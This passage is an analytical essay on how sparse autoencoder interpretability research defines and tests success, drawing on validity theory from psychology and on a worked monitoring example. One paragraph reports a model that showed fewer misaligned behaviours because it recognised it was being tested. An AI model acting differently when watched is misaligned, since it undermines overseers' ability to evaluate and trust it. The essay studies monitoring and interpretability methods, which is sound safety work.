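Smith and colleagues therefore turned to downstream tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They hoped SAEs would beat the baseline, but would also have considered it a good sign if SAEs came close while working in a substantially different way. Bricken's and Cunningham's teams had chosen easier comparisons, and neither had asked whether SAEs could compete with a probe trained on labelled examples.

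| Period | Construct | Measure | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Recovery of the model's features | Similarity to planted directions | Nearly all of them found |
| 2023–2024 | An interpretable account of the activations | Reconstruction at a given L0, automated interpretation | Better than neurons or older SAEs |
| Early 2025 | Usefulness for a known task | Detection and steering scores | Close to simpler methods, or better |
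| From mid-2025 | Discovery of unknown concepts | Findings that pass a later test | Not settled |

The dates are approximate, and the stages overlap. For example, Chanin was still testing scores against planted features in 2026.

The move to downstream tasks made the standard easier because SAEs no longer had to find every feature of the model, but also harder because they had to compete with methods that need much less compute. Each side could therefore accuse the other of changing the standard. Critics had raised the level of performance required, and defenders who replied that SAEs were really for discovery had narrowed what SAEs were supposed to do.

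The change of measure seems justified whatever one thinks SAEs are for. Using artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity wasn't a good guide to feature recovery either.

### DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but said these alone were not enough reason to change direction. Other teams had also reported poor results on probing, steering and unlearning, and researchers had found problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. The few clear wins over baselines mostly involved narrow settings and simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern that programs use to search text). Smith's team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines.

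The team thought the field's heavy investment in SAEs had been most justified when SAEs seemed likely to transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They still saw SAEs as a useful tool for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and did not say that everyone should stop working on them. They said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones, and wanted future research to concentrate on finding and fixing those flaws, and much less on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The team moved to other subjects, including comparing models and studying models that reason at length before answering.

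A team can reasonably make this decision without knowing whether SAEs recover a model's features, as long as it believes other projects will achieve more.

The argument assumes that a method that will eventually serve ambitious goals should already make something new possible. This is plausible for debugging, where a partial explanation can be useful. It is less plausible for enumerative safety, because a method could be making good progress toward a complete list of features and still offer no guarantee. But supporters would then need other evidence that SAEs were making such progress, and falling reconstruction error hadn't provided it.

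Google DeepMind later described a case that seemed to support its decision. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not do better than this simple method. DeepMind's team wrote that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. This is one case, and the team recalled the prediction afterwards, but people have little reason to invent predictions that turned out wrong.

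### The 2025 exchange about aims

In the public exchange that followed Smith and colleagues' post, Nanda recalled three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent each one crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. He said his team had tested the second and third. He still found the first promising but considered it a weaker claim on its own.

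Marks hadn't shared the more ambitious hopes. He was happy to treat SAEs as "just" a tool for fancy clustering, which sorts similar activations into groups and loosely connects those groups to mechanisms in the model. He had long doubted that exhaustive and accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague kind. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. He acknowledged that anyone who had counted on enumerative safety probably had to change their mind.

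Marks instead hoped for help in cases where people lack data that isolates what they care about. For example, a model might answer questions with what it believes or with what it thinks the person believes. If people can only grade answers to questions they can answer themselves, both strategies will usually get full credit, so people can't tell from the grades which one the model is using. Marks hoped people could use interpretability to tell the two apart.

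Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, preferred to talk about "interpreter models" because he was attached to the goal rather than the details of the method. He was excited about unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns without labelled examples, and called it the only way to learn something new.

These different aims help explain why Nanda and Marks disagreed about what the experiment on harmful requests showed. The experiment is largely irrelevant to someone with McGrath's aim, because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

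### One shift or several standards?

This disagreement may have arisen because researchers broadly shared one standard and changed it when SAEs fell short. Alternatively, several groups may have had different standards all along, and the disappointing results only made this obvious.

Under the second explanation, the standard can appear to change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose seven of ten SAE researchers want a complete decomposition and three want help forming hypotheses. If five of the seven give up and leave, most of those who remain will want help forming hypotheses. Someone who read only the remaining researchers' papers might conclude that the field had lowered its standard.

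To tell the explanations apart, we would have to compare individual researchers' stated aims before and after the poor results. If researchers shared one standard that shifted, each person's aims should change. If there were several standards all along, each person's aims should stay much the same, and the disagreements should already appear in older texts. Statements from before 2025 are the best evidence, since people may remember their hopes differently once they know the results.

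Google DeepMind's team is the clearest case of a shift. It wrote that it had given up its guiding goal of reverse-engineering whole networks in favor of more practical goals. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, likewise describes him as having moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models.

Other researchers seem to have changed less. Marks says that in April 2024 he described a core thesis of his research as the idea that even a poor understanding of a model might be enough for safety applications. McGrath was also using his own term for SAEs, "interpreter models", before the exchange. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) used it and presented SAEs as a way to understand and steer a model. The emphasis on learning something new may have come later, but the term predates the poor results of 2025, so he didn't invent it to excuse them.

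The dispute over purposes was also older. In a 2024 discussion of the plan to translate whole networks into latents, one sceptic doubted that SAEs worked well at "their stated purpose". The plan's proponent, who had to guess which purpose the sceptic meant, replied that people had proposed several.

Some researchers kept the ambitious goal after DeepMind gave it up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, Leo Gao argues that researchers should still aim to fully understand how neural networks work. He measures progress by whether they find circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who developed SynthSAEBench with Chanin, defends SAEs in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He admits SAEs didn't help at all in his own interpretability research and still leave about 20% of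 the variance unexplained. But he considers them the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses, and thinks giving up on them is an overcorrection.

According to Garriga-Alonso's post, Lee Sharkey's group left SAE research for theoretical reasons about how it believes models represent concepts, rather than because of results on practical tasks. Sharkey had been on the Conjecture team, so at least one of the people who started this work seems to have judged SAEs by something close to the original standard and still found them inadequate.

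The evidence that the standard changed is strongest for DeepMind, whose team changed what it wanted to measure, how it measured it and what result counted as success within about a year, and said so. Across the field as a whole, the evidence suggests that researchers held different standards from the start. The early publications already listed different purposes, and Cunningham and colleagues cared more about recovering true features than Bricken and colleagues did. But this evidence comes from about a dozen prominent researchers, who are not a representative sample. A more systematic study would record the stated aim, measure and threshold for success in each SAE paper since 2022 and compare papers by the same people, but nobody seems to have done one.

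It is also possible that many researchers never had a definite standard. Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, thinks interpretability researchers worry more about their methods and setbacks than people in any other area of AI, because they are still working out the field's true goals. He doesn't think this puts interpretability in worse shape than other areas, which he believes would benefit from more self-examination.

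### Testing the turn to discovery

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge changes of this kind. Scientists often adjust a theory when one of its predictions fails, and Lakatos didn't object to that. He called an adjustment progressive if it also predicts something new that turns out to be true, and degenerating if it only explains the failure away.

Astronomy provides an example of each. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. Some proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody could confirm that it existed. Anyone who then insisted that Vulcan was too hard to see would have protected Newton's theory without learning anything.

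For SAEs, the change in the standard of success is Peng and colleagues' distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Can researchers use this distinction to predict new successes, or only to excuse the poor detection and steering scores?

There is a good case that the change in standard mostly excuses failures. Peng and colleagues argued in June 2025, after the poor results, that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones, and they supported this with successes that researchers had already reported. Their claim is much more modest than the hopes Nanda recalled. It also doesn't fit all the evidence, since Jørgensen and Hansen later used SAEs to steer towards known concepts with some success.

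But Templeton and colleagues had already made discovery one of their main arguments for SAEs by 2024, so the aim wasn't invented in 2025 to save SAEs. Several discoveries followed. Google DeepMind gives the example of researchers who were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They came across latents that seemed to fire on the name of a person or thing only if the model could recall facts about it, and others that seemed to fire only if it couldn't. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. The researchers hadn't searched for latents that affect whether a model answers, so steering was a real test of their interpretation.

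That test supports one discovery, but it is weaker evidence for SAEs as a method of discovery. An SAE with millions of latents is almost bound to contain something surprising, so predicting that one would turn up was fairly safe. A riskier prediction is that SAEs will find more real concepts than rival methods given the same data. The study of headlines tested this, and SAEs did find more. But several of the same researchers later wrote the argument about discovery, so the result probably helped shape the claim it now supports.

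New comparisons would be more informative. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find unknown concepts that predict people's health or bias the outputs of AI models. If SAEs regularly do better than other methods in areas like these, the turn to discovery will have been progressive, though one favourable comparison is too little to settle the matter. If SAEs lose and their defenders reply that those weren't really discovery tasks, the turn will look much more like the search for Vulcan.

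### Do tools need a purpose in advance?

Some people would reject the demand that researchers state a method's purpose before they develop it. People found most of the laser's uses, for example, after it was built. A commenter on DeepMind's statement argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds that if people judge interpretability against methods that need fewer resources on practical tasks, only research that scores well will survive, even if other work would have produced more understanding.

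The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But the team expects that too many will, because researchers tend to enjoy that kind of work. It recommends that they explore for a limited time, perhaps two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they found.

For this test, the DeepMind team would accept a correct prediction about how some change will affect the model's behaviour, as in the study of what models know. The test doesn't have to be a product or a benchmark. Gao also wants explanations that are faithful to the model, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. They still disagree about reverse-engineering, which DeepMind wants to judge by its practical results.

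The laser is also a somewhat flattering comparison, because we forget the tools that never became useful. Finding a use later also doesn't make the earlier claims true.

Discovery was one of the original hopes for SAEs, so their defenders don't have to appeal to unforeseen uses, but they need more evidence that SAEs are better at discovery than methods that require fewer resources.

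## What would a valid success criterion look like?

Whether SAEs have succeeded at discovery or anything else depends partly on what makes a test of success valid. Psychologists have disagreed about this for decades, and Freiesleben sorts their answers into three accounts. He compares them to decide how to test language models for capabilities such as reasoning. The accounts also apply to SAEs, and researchers would need to collect different evidence under each one.

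### Validity as cause and effect

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand. Correlation isn't enough. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

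A latent labelled "in French" measures a feature of the model only if the model has a feature for French and that feature makes the latent fire. Translating a text into French and seeing the latent fire doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the language of the text affects the latent.

The account also applies to evaluation scores. If a score measures how well an SAE's directions match the model's features, making the match worse should lower the score. Chanin's experiment with shuffled directions tested this without needing a list of the true features. The probing and automated interpretation scores stayed the same, so they can't be valid measures of that match.

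Borsboom (2006) criticises a similar mistake in personality research. Psychologists often find five principal components in people's test scores, and some describe these as biological tendencies that cause behaviour. Borsboom objects that the method calculates the components from the scores, so it can't show by itself that they caused the scores. An SAE likewise calculates its latents from the activations. SAE researchers have a somewhat better case, because under the superposition hypothesis features produce the activations. But they need separate evidence that the hypothesis is true of their model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also argues that a plausible SAE decomposition may not be the one the model uses.

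Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's account asks too much of people who test language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He considers whether mechanistic interpretability could provide evidence of such attributes, but finds its results too fragmentary so far. Other people might look to SAE researchers for this evidence, but the researchers would have to assume that features exist to validate their own scores. They can avoid this circularity by planting features, though the results carry over to a real model only if its features are similar to the planted ones.

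A monitor is much easier to validate on this account because the attribute it detects, the harmfulness of a request, doesn't have to correspond to anything inside the model.

### Validity as an argument for a use

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that validity is a property of the interpretation and use of a score, not of the test itself. A mathematics test might be valid for placing pupils in classes but not for hiring engineers. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) notes that Cronbach later accepted Messick's view that every kind of validity evidence ultimately supports an interpretation.

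Kane's version has two parts, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Researchers set out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion, then give evidence that each one holds. Suppose an SAE monitor gets an AUROC of 0.98 and a company concludes that it can rely on the monitor. The conclusion needs at least four inferences:

1. The monitor would do about as well on other prompts of the same kind.
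2. Real users write prompts of that kind.
3. The people who labelled the test prompts meant the same thing by "harmful" as the company does.
4. At the threshold the company will use, the monitor catches enough harmful prompts and raises few enough false alarms.

None of these mentions the model's features, so the company doesn't need to know whether the SAE recovered any.

Suppose a researcher reports an explained variance of 0.85 and concludes that a diagram of latents shows how the model chooses a verb. To justify that conclusion, the researcher has to show that the unexplained 15% of the variance plays no part in the choice, that the latents correspond to steps the model takes, and that another training run would give much the same diagram. The score supports none of these claims, although it might be good evidence for someone who only wants to compress activations. Each purpose in the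 earlier table of requirements needs its own argument of this kind.

As *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out, Kane also emphasised that more ambitious claims need more evidence. This standard is fair to modest claims, but a researcher can meet it by claiming very little.

Freiesleben mainly objects that this account gives little help in working out what a construct is. Kane recognised this problem. He distinguished observable attributes from theoretical constructs, and thought that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. People can observe whether a monitor flags 95% of harmful prompts, but not whether an SAE recovers the model's features.

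### Validity as a network of predictions

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. He thinks this account explains what a construct means better than Messick and Kane's does and, unlike Borsboom's, doesn't assume that the construct is real.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, on a website that names no author, sketches such a network for SAE latents. For a latent labelled "deception", it would look like this:

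| Prediction | The site's verdict |
|---|---|
| The latent fires on deceptive text | Circular, because the label came from such text |
| Amplifying the latent changes the output | Confirmed for some latents |
| The latent's direction promotes related words | Confirmed for some latents |
| The latent doesn't fire on sarcasm or fiction | Rarely tested |
| Another training run finds the same latent | Partly confirmed |
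| The latent has one role and isn't a blend of several | Open |

*The Five Validity Types* sets out the five levels on which the site grades claims. The site places SAE latents as a class on the lowest two, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". A claim reaches the top level if the construct is coherent, the instrument is reliable, interventions support it, it holds under new conditions, and the researchers' account of it goes no further than the evidence. According to the site, no published paper in mechanistic interpretability has reached that level.

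These verdicts are one proposal, and some are too harsh. Cunningham and colleagues tested their labels on passages that GPT-4 hadn't seen when it wrote the labels, so that evidence isn't simply circular. The site also describes selectivity as untested, but RAVEL checks whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. The complaint about sarcasm and fiction is stronger, because a label can predict a latent's activity very well on random passages even if the latent also fires on things easily confused with what the label describes.

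The site gives a low grade to the claim that latents are units the model computes with. It treats poor agreement between training runs as a limit on the validity of any result, which makes sense for that claim. Poor agreement matters less to a company that trains one SAE and keeps it, because a monitor built on that SAE would still catch the same prompts even if a second run gave different latents.

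When a prediction in the network fails or two SAEs disagree, researchers have to decide what is at fault. For tests of capabilities, Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first. SAE researchers could similarly suspect the SAE first, but if they always did, no result could count against the idea that a model has one correct list of features.

Borsboom and colleagues doubt that a network can identify most psychological constructs. The "French law" latent shows why they might be right, because a real feature and a convenient summary gave the same numbers. A network for SAEs therefore has to include interventions on the model, since their results might differ between the two.

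### A reference dictionary

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares SAEs with a dictionary built from known answers. It uses GPT-2 Small and the same task as Cunningham and colleagues, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier researchers had found that the model's circuit for this task depends on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

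Makelov and colleagues labelled each prompt with these attributes and computed a direction for every possible value. For prompts where the answer is Mary, the direction is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where *a* is the activation. If the average activation is (2,1) over all prompts and (3,1) over the Mary prompts, the direction is (1,0). The rebuilt activation is the overall average plus one direction for each of the three attributes. To change the answer from Mary to John inside the model, researchers subtract Mary's direction and add John's.

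They then tested both kinds of dictionary on whether the reconstruction contains the information the model needs for the task, whether changing a few latents can edit one attribute without affecting the others, and whether the latents' descriptions match their effects.

The check on reconstruction has two halves. The researchers run the model on the rebuilt activations and see how much of its preference for the right name survives. This preference is normally about 3.3, measured as a difference in log probabilities, so a preference of 2.97 would score 0.9. They also replace each activation with the average plus whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and compute

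$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{error}} - m_{\text{average}}|}{|m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{average}}|}$$

where each *m* is the model's average preference in that condition. If the preference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with average activations and 0.6 when the error is added back, the score is 1 − 0.3/3.0, or 0.9. A low score would mean that the dictionary had left out information the model could still use.

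The reference dictionary did well on all three tests. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts and SAEs trained on general text both contained interpretable latents. Some SAEs trained on the task's prompts, with newer designs such as TopK, also let researchers edit the attributes about as effectively as the reference did. That is a good result, but Makelov and colleagues don't claim it for SAEs trained on general text, which people would need for investigating many subjects.

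A reference dictionary is especially useful when an SAE fails. If the reference succeeds on the same activations, the SAE is probably at fault. If both fail, the model may not use the chosen attributes. Nobody could tell these explanations apart in the dispute over harmful requests. But building a reference there would require knowing which attributes matter, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding them for a new task could take a lot of work.

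### Stated assumptions and good explanations

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list four assumptions behind causal claims about SAEs:

- The SAE finds the model's own directions.
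- Its latents can't be broken down into simpler ones.
- Each latent stands for a single concept.
- The SAE captures every feature that affects the model's behaviour.

Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it. The main text would then list the assumptions, test each core assumption or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They argue that "Validation is not identification". For instance, successful steering doesn't show that a latent's direction is one the model itself uses.

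Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect these assumptions is weaker than their argument. One person checked ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions. Lin and Liu report the same result for 30 papers, but the two people who checked them saw only titles, abstracts and similar details, which couldn't have contained such a section. Lin and Liu also say Leask and colleagues showed that SAEs don't find the model's own directions, because smaller SAEs miss latents that larger ones have. That finding is better evidence that SAEs are incomplete, since an SAE can find some of the right directions and miss others.

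Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask instead which of two explanations we should prefer. They draw on philosophy of science for a list of virtues, including simplicity, accuracy on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence. They suspect SAE explanations are too easy to vary, because researchers can almost freely adjust some latents that barely affect the model's output, and can enlarge the dictionary without giving a good reason.

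Which SAE is simpler depends on how researchers measure simplicity. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, the larger SAE described a blue square with one latent and the smaller SAE with two, so the larger has the lower L0. But naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of three colours and one of three shapes (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3). The smaller SAE also has fewer directions to describe, so it is simpler by total description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour description length over L0, and report that it avoided some unwanted splitting of latents in earlier work.

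Their framework helps people choose between explanations, but it doesn't tell them when an explanation is good enough for a purpose.

### Building a criterion

A usable criterion starts with who will use the result and what they will decide with it. The claim being tested should then be as specific as possible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a latent that might predict sentiment, steer it, or be part of how the model computes it. Each of these claims requires a different test.

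The scope of the claim also matters. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example can show that a small circuit is enough for a behaviour, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. Enumerative safety also depends on ruling things out.

A valid test would compare the SAE with the best method people would otherwise use, giving both the same labelled data and a similar amount of work. If the claim is that training the SAE produced the result, the test should also include an SAE with random parts. The test data should resemble the intended use, and nobody should see it until the methods are final.

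The margin is the smallest advantage that would change the user's decision, and it has to be larger than the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that thresholds for success may have no theoretical grounding. Knowing what the SAE is for provides some grounding, because a company that wants to detect fraud can work out how many extra frauds an SAE would have to catch to be worth its cost.

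Finally, researchers should say in advance what result would refute the claim. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) tested 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks against thresholds set beforehand and rejected 13 of them.

Here is how an imaginary company might apply this to one SAE, which it has trained on its chat model and wants to use in two ways:

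| | Monitor | Discovery tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Send requests for help with fraud to a human reviewer | Find kinds of question that the model often gets wrong |
| Claim | Latents catch more fraud requests than the rival at the same rate of false alarms | Latents lead to more confirmed and previously unlisted problems than the rival does |
| Rival | A linear probe trained on the same 2,000 labelled prompts | A language model that reads the same 5,000 conversations and suggests problems |
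| Test data | 1,000 new fraud requests, including unfamiliar scams and languages, and 100,000 harmless prompts | 20,000 new conversations, labelled by people who don't know which method made each suggestion |
| Margin | At least 2 percentage points more of the fraud requests | At least 10 more confirmed problems, from 100 suggestions each |
| Refuted if | The 95% interval for the difference is entirely below 2 points | The 95% interval for the difference is entirely below 10 |

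If the whole interval is above the margin, the SAE passes. If the interval includes the margin, the company needs more data.

For the monitor, the company sets each threshold so that 0.5% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm. Of the 1,000 fraud requests, both methods catch 750, the probe alone catches 150, the SAE alone catches 30, and both miss 70. The probe catches 90% and the SAE 78%. The SAE's rate minus the probe's is −12 points, with a 95% interval of about −14.5 to −9.5, so the claim is refuted.

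For discovery, the company removes duplicates and problems its engineers had already listed. It counts a suggestion as confirmed if the model makes significantly more mistakes on new conversations of that kind, at the 5% level. The SAE gets 48 confirmed suggestions and the language model 24. At most about five on each list should be confirmed by chance. If we treat the suggestions as independent, the difference of 24 has a 95% interval of about 11 to 37, so the SAE passes. With only 40 suggestions each and similar percentages, the interval would be roughly 4 to 44 percentage points, and the result would be undecided.

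The same SAE has passed one test and failed the other, but the results don't contradict each other. Missed cases do less harm in discovery than in monitoring, as in the protest headlines example.

After seeing the monitoring result, a supporter of SAEs might suggest using both detectors, which together catch 930 requests, including 30 that only the SAE caught. This is a new claim, so the company would have to write a new criterion and collect new prompts to test it. Using both detectors could double the false alarm rate to 1%, so the fair comparison is with a probe whose threshold is lowered until its false alarm rate is also 1%. That probe might catch just as many requests.

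### Can a young science define its aims in advance?

The philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), suggests an objection to this. Early thermometer makers needed fixed points for their scales, such as the boiling point of water. But they couldn't check that water always boils at the same temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. They improved their instruments and their idea of temperature together, over many decades. If they had been required to finish defining temperature first, they might never have started.

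This is a good reason not to fix a construct permanently, but a much weaker reason not to fix a claim for one study. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without first settling what temperature was. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another across the scale, which was a clear enough test for an instrument to fail. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

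Researchers can apply a similar test to SAEs. Individual latents do badly on it, since separately trained SAEs seem to share only about 30% of them. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the subspaces latents span together can be reproducible even when the individual latents are not. Researchers might therefore do better to study groups of latents. Agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove that these groups are the model's own units, but it would give researchers a more stable object to test.

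Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to revise as evidence comes in. They describe how neuroscientists first tried to explain perception with single cells, such as those that respond to faces, and later turned to the joint activity of many cells and how it changes over time. Psychologists revised their constructs too. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how evidence gradually accumulated that short-term memory and working memory are connected but distinct.

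SAE researchers can revise their constructs in the same way, as long as they test the revised claim on new data. Constructs won't improve with time unless researchers do this testing. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test nomological networks, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

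### Do practical criteria miss understanding?

Both tests in the example concern tasks a company wants done. Hu and colleagues regard learning how a network represents information and produces behaviour as a scientific discovery in itself, and an SAE could contribute to that without outperforming a probe on any task.

A criterion can also test understanding of a model, even when that understanding has no practical use. Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses a certain latent's direction to decide whether to answer in French. A rival claim could be that the model uses another direction that also separates French from English, such as the difference between the mean activations for the two languages. The researcher would look for edits to the activations for which the two claims predict different results, write down both sets of predictions, and try the edits on new prompts. If the rival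 claim's predictions of the model's language were more accurate by more than the agreed margin, the original claim would be refuted.

This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that practical usefulness is only one kind of fruitfulness. They define fruitfulness as success on data that wasn't available when someone proposed the explanation. The poem experiment was fruitful in this sense, because the graph predicted when changing the planned word would affect the rhyme.

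Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that unite many findings or appeal to general laws, which no single experiment can measure. They find SAEs weak in both respects, and wonder whether listing a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle without learning how the species evolved or interact. A list of latents could still be a useful start, since naturalists needed catalogues before anyone could explain where species came from. But the comparison is weaker if retraining an SAE produces different latents, because naturalists could go back and find the same beetles.
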